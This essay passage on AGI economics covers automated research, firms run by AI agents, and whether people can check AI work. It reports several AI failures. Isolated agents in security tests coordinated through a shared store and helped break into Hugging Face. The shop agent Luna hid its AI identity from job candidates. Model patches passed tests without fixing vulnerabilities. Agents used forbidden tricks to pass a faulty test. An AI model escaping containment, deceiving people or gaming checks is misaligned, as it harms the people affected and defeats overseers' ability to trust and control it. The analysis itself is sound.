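Both accounts describe successes, and a company that sells AI has a reason to emphasise what its product did. They also include little about the many routine decisions in a research group, such as which of fifty promising experiments should get chips that the company could otherwise use to serve its customers.

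### Restrepo's model of science

An economy with AGI would face the same choice on a larger scale, and Restrepo extends his model to cover it. In many standard theories of growth, technological progress depends on the number of researchers, because only people have ideas. Restrepo lets compute produce ideas too. In his model, technology improves each year at the rate

g_Z = G / Z^β,

where Z is the level of technology, G is the amount of scientific work done and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 2, an economy whose technology is twice as advanced needs four times as much scientific work to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

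When only people can do science, population size limits G, and progress eventually fades if the population shrinks. Under AGI, machines can do every kind of scientific work, so G grows in line with compute. Human scientists can still add to G, but their share becomes tiny, like that of other workers in the model.

Progress is steady when G grows just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case technology grows at the rate g_Q/β, where g_Q is the growth rate of compute. Output gains twice, because extra compute does more production work and better technology makes all production more efficient. Its growth rate is therefore

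g_Y = g_Q × (1 + 1/β).

If compute grows by 20 per cent a year and β is 2, technology improves by 10 per cent a year and output grows by 30 per cent. Output would grow by only 20 per cent if all the compute went to production, and by only 10 per cent if it all went to science. Restrepo calculates that science should get a third of the compute in the long run if β is 2 and future income counts as much as present income. Its share should be larger early on, because an early discovery raises output in every later year.

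At 30 per cent a year, output would double in less than three years. But this would not be an explosion in Restrepo's sense, because the growth rate would stay at 30 per cent. More compute produces more research, but ideas also become harder to find, and the two effects balance. Output growth would rise to 60 per cent only if compute grew by 40 per cent a year instead of 20. Output growth could speed up without limit only if compute growth did too.

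Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, and his conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. AI scientists might invent cheaper chips and faster ways of building data centres. If the economy spent a fixed share of its output on new compute, more compute would improve technology and raise output, which would fund still more compute. With that one change, Restrepo's equations produce explosive growth, at least until energy, land or something else ran short. He also assumes that the compute needed for each task eventually stops falling. If AI research kept lowering it, the effect would resemble a growing supply of chips. His model therefore shows that automating science is not enough by itself to cause explosive growth, but it doesn't rule out such growth.

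### Could one breakthrough end human research?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that researchers will lose their work suddenly. In a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argued that no milestone that companies reach in the laboratory would put everyone out of work at once. He and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology", meaning that it could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but through the same stages as earlier inventions such as electricity. Physicists discovered the principles of electromagnetism long before factories ran on electric motors. Narayanan also thinks that a system's test scores are a poor guide to its effect on employment, because other things determine whether people can use it.

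He expects research jobs to change radically, and he advises researchers to develop judgement, taste and other skills that complement AI. He thinks people who assume AI will soon replace them, and rush to get rich first, may miss the best time in history to learn these skills. His framework applies only until some break with the past, such as AI systems that improve themselves, though he doesn't expect even that to end everyone's work overnight.

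Mathematics has been a severe test of this view since July. Most of what delayed the adoption of electricity is absent in mathematics, because a proof needs no factory or regulator's approval and other mathematicians can use it the day it appears. Within five months, young mathematicians had become much gloomier about their careers, but people were still choosing the problems and explaining the answers in December. The enzymes fit Narayanan's account better. The agents found them in less than a day, but a treatment based on them would need laboratory work and clinical trials that could take years.

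Restrepo and Narayanan disagree less than they seem to, because Restrepo describes where an economy with AGI ends up, without giving a date, while Narayanan discusses how quickly things change. Restrepo's account of the transition allows for either a gradual or a sudden loss of research work. The loss would be sudden if the only thing stopping AI from doing researchers' last valuable task were a missing method, such as a way to recognise a question worth asking, and somebody then found it.

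Narayanan would be wrong if one such method worked in mathematics, biology and economics alike, and right if each field had its own obstacles, such as slow experiments or data that nobody had collected. An experiment could help to tell which is more likely. Two groups of AI agents would get the same compute and a year to work in several fields, with experienced researchers choosing the questions for one group and no human directing the other. Experts would then judge the results without knowing which group had produced them. If the researchers made no difference in any field, their judgement would no longer be a reason to employ them. If they helped in biology but not in mathematics, human research would probably end one field at a time.

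## How would a company be run if AI agents did most of the work?

Managers, like senior researchers, choose what to work on and who will do it. They also deal with broken ovens, late deliveries and staff disputes. AI agents can already do parts of this job, and a startup has put agents in charge of a shop and a café. How much more of the job agents could take on depends on how well they work with people and each other, as well as how well they do single tasks.

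### What managers do

In a company with five bakeries, managers set goals, such as opening a sixth shop, and divide the work among bakers, drivers and shop staff. They handle exceptions, meaning cases the normal routine doesn't cover, such as a customer who finds glass in a loaf. They also settle conflicts, for instance when the sales team promises 500 wedding cakes that the bakers can't make.

Agents are probably best suited to dividing up the work, because they can read every order and every rota. They can also handle many exceptions once they recognise them, but an agent could easily miss one complaint about glass among forty about stale crusts. Conflicts are harder to hand over. An agent can find the mistake if sales and production disagree because one of them has the wrong figures, but if the company must choose between more customers and better cakes, somebody has to decide which matters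 more.

An agent could also decide what the company should aim for, but the owners might not like its choice. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may copy a rival's product or pay its suppliers late. Employees get vague instructions as well, but they fill in the gaps from norms they share with their employer. Developers cannot fully specify what they train an agent to pursue, so the company's owners can't be sure that it will fill in the gaps as they would.

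### Should people approve the result?

People could run such a company by setting a goal, having agents carry it out and approving the result. For example, the owner of a bakery chain might ask for a sixth shop costing less than $400,000. Agents would compare sites, negotiate the lease, order the ovens and draw up a rota, and she would sign the contracts.

A manager's final approval could make the result worse. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong in which several decision-makers review a decision in turn. Each may correct a mistake or introduce a new one, and the reviewers with the highest ratio of corrections to new mistakes should go last. Suppose 200 of 1,000 invoices contain mistakes. An agent corrects 80 per cent of the mistakes and spoils 2 per cent of the correct invoices, which leaves 56 wrong. The manager then corrects half of the wrong invoices but spoils 5 per cent of the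 correct ones, which leaves 75 wrong. If the manager goes first and the agent last, only 45 are wrong at the end.

A more careful manager, who spoiled only 0.5 per cent of the correct invoices, should go last, because that order would leave 33 mistakes instead of 39. Zhong's model also assumes that everyone agrees on what a correct decision is, which is true of an invoice but not of a plan to open a sixth bakery.

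Hadfield and Koh expect people to keep the final decision for now, but they don't think this is inevitable. In a fact-checking experiment they cite, letting the AI decide alone whenever it was confident enough gave close to the best results. With this approach, people would handle only the cases the AI was unsure about.

### When agents ask people for help

Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, economists at IESE Business School, model companies in which workers attempt problems and solvers help with those the workers can't solve. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2024), people who know less become workers, and people who know more become managers, who act as the solvers. AI can take either role, so it displaces some people and changes which managers work with which workers.

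Their later paper, *The Turing Valley* (2026), gives everyone two kinds of knowledge. Suppose that settling an insurance claim takes both medicine and law, and that AI knows more medicine than people do but less law. Machines attempt the claims and pass on the ones they can't settle to a person, who spends six minutes on each whether or not she can help. She gets through ten an hour. If she can help with 60 per cent of them, the company settles six extra claims, and competition between employers pushes her pay up to the value of those six. With each settled claim worth 1, her pay is

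w = q/c,

where q is the share of the machines' questions that she can help with and c is the time each question takes. The formula assumes that machines are plentiful, so that renting one costs no more than it could earn alone.

When AI gets better at medicine, already its strong subject, her pay rises, because the only questions the machines stop asking are about claims she couldn't have helped with either. If 10 such questions in every 100 disappear, she can help with at least 60 of the remaining 90.

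When AI learns more law, the effect on a human legal expert's pay depends on whether she and the AI can combine partial answers, which Ide and Talamàs call superadditive communication. Suppose they can, so that AI does the medical part of a claim while she does the legal part. Then every question that AI no longer asks is one she could have helped with. If she could help with 60 of 100 questions and AI stops asking 30 of them, she can help with only 30 of the remaining 70, or 43 per cent, and her pay falls by more than a quarter.

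With additive communication, people and machines can exchange only complete answers, so she can help only with claims she could settle alone. Suppose she could settle 20 in every 100. AI's new legal knowledge again removes 30 claims, but she could have settled only 3 of them, because the rest needed more medicine than she knows. She can now settle 17 of the remaining 70, or 24 per cent, and her pay rises.

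People with one strong subject may therefore earn the most alongside an AI that developers have deliberately left weak in that subject, as long as the person and the AI can combine their knowledge. If the two can only swap complete answers, people with a large gap in their knowledge may earn the most alongside AGI. But Ide and Talamàs assume that there is always another problem to attempt and that every solution is worth the same. A real insurer has a limited number of claims, and machines that knew everything could settle them all.

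It is unclear which kind of communication is more common in real offices. Ide and Talamàs point out that studies of teams of people and AI usually measure the team's results without recording how the partners combined their knowledge. Their model also leaves out cooperation between agents, because all its machines have the same knowledge and would gain nothing by consulting one another.

### Competence and coordination

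Cooperation between agents is central to *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026), an essay by Imas, now director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, with Andrew Koh and Shane Legg. They distinguish competence (skill at tasks such as coding) from coordination (the ability to work with others). Most AI tests measure a single agent's competence.

Their formal paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), uses coordination to explain why companies stop growing, a question that the economist Ronald Coase raised in 1937. A larger company can divide its work more finely. But its staff also spend more time in meetings, lose details when they pass work on, and pursue their own department's aims. In the paper's main example, output per worker is highest when a company has

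m* = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

workers, where y is their average coordination. Specialists in the example have a y of 0.75, so the best size is six. If y were 0.9, it would be about 16, and if y were 0.99, it would be 174. Once y reaches 1, there is no best size, because output per worker keeps rising as the company grows. Imas and colleagues call AI above this threshold supercooperative. Competence isn't in the formula, because greater skill raises output in companies of every size by the same proportion.

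The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A product needs both skills, and the weaker one holds it back. Each specialist alone therefore has a competence of only 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of both reaches 5. An AI system with a competence of 2 would beat everyone in a solo test, yet its copies would produce less than half as much as an equally large and well-coordinated human team. The coordinators are the worst at both tasks and would earn 0.70 alone, but they earn 2.41 in a company because they help the others work together.

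Imas and colleagues then add AI agents that companies can copy for a computing cost of 1 each. The model has a large market, which can absorb any amount of output, and a small one.

| AI's abilities | Companies | People |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Two companies of seven people | All employed; specialists earn 4.15 and coordinators 2.41 |
| Average human competence and coordination | AI companies with about seven agents each compete with people | All employed; specialists earn 2.90 and coordinators 1.30 |
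| Better than everyone at both tasks, with average coordination | AI companies still have about seven agents each | All employed; specialists earn 0.39 and coordinators 0.48 |
| Supercooperative, with modest task skills | One giant AI company in the large market; human and mixed companies in the small one | Specialists employed; some coordinators lose their jobs |
| Supercooperative and better than everyone at both tasks | One giant AI company in the large market | Specialists employed in the small market; coordinators lose their jobs |

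The last row describes AI that has only just passed both thresholds. The paper doesn't cover what happens to jobs as AI improves beyond that point.

### Would wages change before employment?

Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment or market structure. In the example, specialists' pay falls by 91 per cent before anyone loses a job. They keep working because they would get only 0.25 if they stopped.

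The drop from 4.15 to 2.90 is less serious than it looks because competition from AI also lowers the price of what the companies sell, from 0.30 to about 0.20 by the paper's formulas. A specialist's pay buys about as much of the product as before, and a coordinator's buys about a fifth less. But cheaper products don't help either of them pay the rent, just as they don't help the hospital cleaner.

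Pay changes first only if it can fall. In another version of the example, people won't work for less than 1. As AI gets better at tasks, a mixed company gradually replaces its specialists while their pay stays at 1. If AI gets better at coordination instead, all twelve specialists keep their jobs until AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85. AI-only companies then become cheaper, and all twelve lose their jobs at once. A high minimum wage could have a similar effect in a real economy.

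### How well agents work together now

Imas and colleagues think weak coordination helps explain why AI has changed the economy so little. They cite 2025 research in which multi-agent systems failed at 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, and adding agents worsened step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 per cent. Models have improved a great deal since then, but in September 2026 Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, still attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents.

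Agents have some advantages over human colleagues. Copies of one model can pass on everything they have done so far without summarising it, and they have no careers to protect. However, they can also cooperate in harmful ways. During security tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared store of software and used it to exchange 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues cite this as a breakdown in alignment, but it also suggests that agents may be closer to large-scale coordination than the test results imply.

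If agents pass the threshold, one company could supply a large market more cheaply than several could. Suppose 16 times as many agents produce 32 times as much. Each unit then costs half as much to make, and a smaller rival can't match the price. In a small market, no company can sell enough to gain this advantage, so human companies can survive.

The model can't show whether such a giant would overcharge its customers, because it assumes that a rival could always offer to replace the whole industry on better terms, so even the giant only breaks even. A company that owned the best AI model and most of the data centres would be much harder to replace. Hadfield and Koh add that agents produce useful training data as they work. The company can use this data to improve its agents and then copy the improvement to all of them, which would widen its lead.

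### A shop and a café managed by AI

Trials of AI-run businesses have so far been small. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, aims to build autonomous organisations "without humans in the loop", according to Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*. Its first was a vending machine in Anthropic's office, part of an experiment called Project Vend. Andon Labs describes the machine as "a huge hit", though this does not show that it made a profit. Another vending machine it helped set up went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked the AI into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

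In 2026 the company moved on to a real shop, Andon Market. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and put Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, in charge. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna chose the products, designed the branding and commissioned a mural. It also advertised jobs, interviewed candidates by phone and decided whom to hire. It did not tell some candidates that it was an AI, because it judged that knowing this would make them less likely to take the job.

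The shop opened on 1 April. Thirteen days later, *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, reported growing revenue, a book club and deals with local artists, but also suppliers who had stopped replying and tools that didn't work. The shop started with $100,000 in March and had $61,186 left five months later, according to LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026). Some of the difference may have paid for stock and fittings, so it doesn't measure the loss. In September, Slashdot linked to an account by a visitor who found no customers in the shop. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to advertise Andon Labs.

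Luna had hired three people, and over the summer it decided to dismiss one of them. It had written a staff handbook that required a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. LobsterBlog counts 27 times that Luna told late staff "no worries".

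Luna acted only after people at Andon Labs prompted it to compare the employee's record with the handbook, according to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai*. Pandey (2026) notes in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that people also reviewed and carried out the dismissal. Andon Labs was the man's legal employer throughout.

Luna could write a sensible rule, but it did not remember the rule or notice unprompted that someone was breaking it. Handling exceptions depends heavily on both. Better memory might soon fix part of the problem, but noticing may be a separate skill, since a human manager who forgot the handbook would probably still have noticed that the shop kept opening late.

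Andon Labs also rented a café in Stockholm and gave another agent, Mona, a budget and full authority over its operations. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported the results after two weeks. That is too short to tell whether the results came from good management or customers' curiosity, and the San Francisco shop also reported growth at that stage. A better test would give a human manager the same budget for a similar shop nearby and compare the two after a year. That would still test only one agent managing a few people, not the large teams of agents in Imas and colleagues' model.

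### Contracts between agents

If a bakery's agent orders flour from a mill's agent, the mill needs to know whether the agent really acts for the bakery, how much it may spend and whether it has broken earlier contracts. Human traders check these things using names, company registers and credit records. Hadfield and Koh argue that agents need similar institutions. Each agent could be registered to a person or company responsible for it, or it could have its own legal standing and assets, though both options raise difficult liability questions.

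Records of past behaviour would help honest agents find partners, but a permanent blacklist might exclude an agent for one accident, and a record that an agent could erase would be worthless. Hadfield and Koh also suggest licensing agents that work in fields such as law or finance, as human professionals are licensed.

Payment is a less obvious problem. Human partners keep informal agreements going partly because one can pay the other when circumstances change. An AI agent trained only to serve as many customers as possible has no use for money, so its partner can't keep an agreement going this way.

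Owners also need to know how their agents have learned to treat customers. Hadfield and Koh cite studies in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, in the laboratory and in real markets. A company could therefore profit from something like a cartel that nobody there had proposed.

Copies of one model may also make the same mistake at the same time. Automated trading probably worsened the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which wiped about $1 trillion off share values in 15 minutes. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes containing such failures by giving agents marketplaces that are partly separate from the human economy. Agents there could bid for what they need in their own currency. If two travellers wanted the same hotel room, for example, one traveller's agent could give it up for payment and spend the money on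 something its user wanted more. Controls on exchanging this currency for ordinary money could stop a crash from spreading to the human economy.

Tomašev and colleagues want such safeguards in place beforehand because agents will often act too fast for people to supervise them. They accept that a completely sealed marketplace would be useless, since agents have to buy and sell real things. A separate currency could keep a crash from spreading to the banks, but the bakery would still run out of flour. Fairness is another problem, because more capable agents negotiate better deals for their users. One company can't create the separation alone, and they expect agents to join the existing economy unless many parties agree on something else.

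### Could directors govern a company they can't follow?

Directors already govern companies whose work they can't follow in detail. An airline's directors can't judge an engine repair, but they can set budgets, read accident reports, hire auditors and dismiss the chief executive. They could still do much of this if agents did the work. At Andon Market, the bank balance showed that money was running out, and comparing the employee's record with the handbook revealed the lateness. Neither check required following all of Luna's decisions. The board would need written rules, records that the agents can't alter and somebody with a reason to look at them.

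Directors would have fewer independent sources of information. In a human company, an unhappy accountant may tell a director that the figures are wrong. If copies of one AI model keep the books, audit them and write the board's papers, they may all make the same mistake. An auditor that uses another developer's model would help, though the two models might share some weaknesses.

*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) cites evidence that companies are removing layers of management as they adopt AI, and models how AI lets each manager supervise more people. Having fewer managers saves money, but it also leaves a director with fewer people to ask what is really happening.

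The board's power to dismiss would change too. A board can replace a chief executive and keep the rest of the staff, but if every agent in the company runs on one supplier's model, abandoning that model means replacing most of the workforce at once. The board can credibly threaten to do this only if it has already tested an alternative. The supplier may also reveal little about how it built the model. Hadfield and Koh warn that AI companies could manipulate what they disclose, much as banks have learned to game regulators' stress tests.

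Directors could still test a plan they didn't understand. If the agents recommended replacing every recipe in the five bakeries, the board could approve the change in one shop and compare its sales and complaints with those of the other four. This works for decisions that a company can make on a small scale and reverse, but not for a merger. Testing also takes time, and a rival whose board approves everything immediately may win the customers first.

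## Can people check the work of AI systems that outperform them?

People can sometimes check work they couldn't have produced. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can confirm a finished grid in a minute. But most patients can't judge a diagnosis, and a company's directors may need years to learn whether a strategy was sound. Even when people can check an AI system's work, they will do it only if someone thinks the check is worth paying for.

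### Two costs and four zones of work

An agent takes over a task when it costs less than a worker, and a check is worthwhile when it costs less than somebody's budget for it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu model how these two costs change. The simplest version ranks tasks by difficulty from 0 to 1 and gives the cost of automating task i as

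c_A(i) = i / K,

where K is the amount of compute. If compute doubles, every task becomes half as expensive to automate. The cost of checking is

c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S,

where w is the expert's wage, t(i) is the time before a mistake would come to light, and S is the expert's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds and a bad investment only after years. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can foresee some problems without waiting for them to happen.

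Suppose a mistake in a building's design takes 20 months to appear, and an expert charges $1,000 for each month of responsibility. If S is 10, the check costs $2,000. If S falls to 5, it costs $4,000, and a builder with a budget of $3,000 will go without it. Hiring a more experienced expert doesn't always lower the cost. An expert with twice the experience who charges three times as much per month makes the check 50 per cent more expensive.

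Compute doesn't appear in the second formula. Agents can therefore take on more and more tasks while people can afford to check only about as many as before. Catalini, Hui and Wu call the difference the measurability gap. If agents can cheaply do 70 of an economy's 100 tasks and people can afford to check 50, the gap is 20. The number of tasks that agents do unchecked may be higher, because some of the 50 may be tasks that agents can't yet do cheaply. With ten such tasks, the four zones in the model look like this:

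| | People can afford to check | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents are cheap** | Safe Industrial Zone: 40 tasks, such as writing code that works or fails at once | Runaway Risk Zone: 30 tasks, such as planning a company's strategy |
| **Agents are expensive** | Human Artisan Zone: 10 tasks, such as restoring a chair | Pure Tacit Zone: 20 tasks, such as mentoring a new manager |

More compute moves tasks from the bottom row to the top. Once agents can do all 100 cheaply, 50 go unchecked.

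The model has not been tested empirically. The paper calls its predictions testable but doesn't estimate the size of the gap or show that it is growing. Part of its conclusion also follows from a definition. The paper assumes that only people can do checking that nobody can reduce to measurements, and it counts a check as ordinary automated work once a machine can do it reliably. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, enough compute can replace people at everything, so checking can't hold back growth forever. The two models therefore differ on whether any checking would remain beyond machines under AGI, and neither offers evidence on that point.

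### Why a firm might skip a worthwhile check

Suppose an agent plans repairs to gas pipes, and an engineer can check each plan for $50 and catch every error. The agent makes an error in 2 per cent of plans, and each error costs the firm $1,000 and people outside the firm $5,000. Without a check, the firm expects to lose $20 per repair, so it saves $30 by skipping the check. The expected loss to society as a whole is $120 per repair, so for society the check is worth its cost. Over 10,000 unchecked repairs, the firm saves $300,000 and outsiders lose about $1 million.

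A more accurate agent can make this worse. The firm benefits from checking only if the error rate is above 5 per cent, whereas society benefits at any rate above about 0.8 per cent. If the agent errs 6 per cent of the time, the firm checks every repair and outsiders lose nothing. If the firm upgrades to an agent that errs 2 per cent of the time, it stops checking, and outsiders lose an average of $100 per repair. The firm would keep checking if it had to pay for all the damage, but whether it has to depends on liability law.

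Competition adds to the pressure to skip checks. If customers can't tell a checked repair from an unchecked one, they will tend to buy the cheaper one, and careful firms will lose business. A firm that checks also produces tools and knowledge about failures that its rivals can use without paying.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* measures the resulting harm as

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L,

where L is the amount of work agents do, s is the share that people can verify, and τ, from 0 to 1, is how closely the agents follow what people intended. If agents do 1,000 tasks, people verify 600 and τ is 0.95, X is 20. If agents then do 10,000 tasks and people still verify only 600, X rises to 470. The agents are no worse than before, but ten times as much work has produced more than 23 times as much harm.

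### Who will train the checkers?

People usually learn to recognise bad work by doing the work themselves. A junior auditor who has reconciled hundreds of accounts notices when a figure looks wrong. If agents take over the reconciling, the firm saves money now but may have no senior auditors later. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this the missing junior loop. In their model, a person's experience settles at

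S* = (T_work + T_practice) / d,

where T_work is the time spent on routine work, T_practice is the time spent on exercises, and d is the rate at which experience fades.

Suppose auditors do 1,500 hours of routine work a year, do no training exercises, and lose a tenth of their experience annually. Their experience settles at 15,000 hours. If agents take over 1,000 of the 1,500 hours, it eventually falls to 5,000, and at the same wage each check costs three times as much. Half of that fall takes about seven years. A firm could therefore stop training people long before it noticed a shortage, and once it did notice, it would need years to train more.

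Exercises could replace the lost work as training. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) notes that AI may help to train experts faster than ever. An auditor could practise on a hundred simulated frauds in a month, more than most auditors see in a career. But an employer that pays for 1,000 hours of practice a year gets no accounts reconciled during those hours, and the trainee may then leave for a competitor. Simulation is also limited because, as the modellers point out, a computer that can simulate every situation in a job perfectly can probably do the job too.

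Existing experts may also train their own replacements. Each time a lawyer corrects a contract drafted by an agent, she creates an example that the next agent can learn from. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls this the codifier's curse. Lawyers as a group might be better off keeping their knowledge to themselves, but if one refuses to sell it, a colleague with similar knowledge will sell it instead. Replacing the lawyer is less worrying than the missing training if the agent learns to check contracts as well as she does. The danger is that it learns only to draft contracts that look like hers, and her skill at spotting unfamiliar problems is lost when she retires.

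### Evidence on junior hiring

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll provider. It found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026) found that by June 2026 employment in this group was about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in less exposed jobs. A year earlier the shortfall had been 15 per cent. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people, not dismissed more of them, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

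The losses were in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while employment rose among experienced workers in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice. We would expect this pattern if firms were keeping the workers who can check AI's work but no longer training new ones.

Catalini, Hui and Wu go further than the researchers who produced the earlier 16 per cent figure when they cite it as direct evidence for their theory. Smith reports that those researchers describe the patterns without claiming that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. Estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring have also become more sensitive to how the researchers set them up.

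*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no such damage in a different kind of data, official US survey data for June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader measure showed no significant increase either. Wu also co-authored the checking model.

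Both findings could be true. A graduate who fails to get a job as a programmer and becomes a shop assistant counts as employed, but she won't learn to recognise bad code. The future supply of checkers therefore depends more on employment in particular occupations than on the overall unemployment rate. But fewer junior jobs would cause a shortage only if firms trained too few people for the checking they later needed, and it is too early to see that in the data.

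### Do human reviewers improve AI decisions?

A bank could ask a loan officer to approve each loan that an AI system proposes, to step in only when something looks unusual, or to set targets and review the total results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls these positions "in the loop," "on the loop" and "over the loop." Reviewing only the totals takes the least time, but the officer is slow to discover harm to an individual borrower.

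Having a person approve each decision is safer only if the reviewer does more than agree. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Aviation has long had both problems. In a 1999 study cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when they had automation.

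*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could improve on the accuracy of an AI system that outperformed them. More than 420 online participants and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered the same questions, which ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception. On the 952 questions used for the comparison, the AI got 68.9 per cent right and the participants' majority answer got 49.9 per cent. When the researchers used confidence ratings to choose between the AI's answer and the participants' answer, the score was 69.3 per cent.

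People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so even always picking the better answer would have raised the score to about 78 per cent. The combination missed most of that gain because the AI was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

Showing people the AI's suggestions helped, but mostly by persuading them to agree. On questions where the AI was least confident, participants saw its two most likely answers with explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the AI's own 37.7. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestions were correct, but by only 5.3 points where they were wrong, a difference that could be chance. The participants weren't specialists, and specialists might have caught more mistakes. But today's best models are much stronger than GPT-5-mini and probably leave fewer mistakes that a person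 could catch.

People did better in a study of debt cases. In the United States, a creditor can win by default if the debtor doesn't respond, but the court is still supposed to check that the claim meets the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 66 law students to review such cases with or without an AI assistant, which assessed each requirement and highlighted the relevant passages in the files. Students who had the assistant were 6.0 per cent more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster. They were also more accurate than the assistant alone on six of seven requirements, but by three percentage points at most, and those differences were not statistically significant.

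The two studies probably differ because the students could easily check the advice. When the assistant gave the date of a debtor's last payment, a student could look at the highlighted line, but checking an answer to a graduate physics question required knowing physics. *Trusting the Tool* reports a similar pattern in earlier research, in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking an answer was easy compared with working it out, but could otherwise increase it. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, but it means doing the work twice, which most employers bought the AI to avoid.

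Reviewers also need time. Staff at the Los Angeles court that supplied the cases spent about four minutes checking each one for more than a dozen requirements, and the files averaged about 55 pages. In a random sample of 92 requests, Worledge and colleagues found that the court had granted all of them, including six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The law students had up to ten minutes and a checklist. In 11 reviews of seriously defective cases, students without AI rejected eight and students with it rejected nine. The court's routine approval had nothing to do with AI, and the students made most of the improvement without it.

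When an AI system is very accurate, it is also hard to tell whether its reviewer is still checking. If the system makes one mistake in 1,000 cases and a reviewer handles 50 a day, she gets a case with a mistake about once a month, and she would be right 99.9 per cent of the time if she approved everything unread. Her employer could test whether she still reads the files by adding cases with known errors, but few of the people who rely on her signature would know the result.

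### Work that is easy to check

Some work is easy to check even if nobody understands how the machine did it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites mathematical proofs, which a computer can check, and predicted protein shapes, which biologists can compare with the real ones. Its examples of work that is hard to check include thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term effects.

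Other work only looks easy to check. A software test covers only what its author thought of, so code can pass the test without doing its job. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the security company 1Password asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex security flaws. Few of the repairs closed every known way to exploit the flaw without breaking something else. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added fragile code that passed the tests but didn't fix the cause. The researchers chose hard cases, and newer models may do better. But a manager who looked only at the test results would have accepted many of the bad repairs.

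### AI systems that check other AI systems

AI could do much of the checking that people have no time for. In the debt cases, the assistant on its own was more accurate than unassisted students on all seven requirements, and it doesn't get tired. If AI can do the checking, the cost of checking falls as compute grows, like the cost of automation, and the measurability gap may close.

Using one AI system to check another works well if the two make different mistakes. Suppose agents complete 10,000 tasks and get 200 wrong. A checker that misses a tenth of the mistakes leaves 20. If the checker is a copy of the same model, it may have the same blind spots and miss, say, four-fifths of the mistakes, which leaves 160. The firm may not notice the difference, since it sees only that both systems agree on almost everything. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this false confidence. They assume in their model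 that shared errors are a large problem, but they don't measure how large.

Human checkers can also share an AI's errors if they read its answer first and adopt it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which seeing a model's score did not make people's decisions more accurate, because they anchored on the number. An AI checker from another developer might therefore be more independent than a person in a hurry. To find out, a firm could have experts examine a random sample of completed tasks without seeing either system's verdict. If they checked 500 of the 10,000 tasks, they would expect to find about one remaining mistake with the good checker and eight with the copy. Testing the AI checker this way would take people far less time than checking all the work.

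### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together can also pick up bad habits from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by using a trick that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

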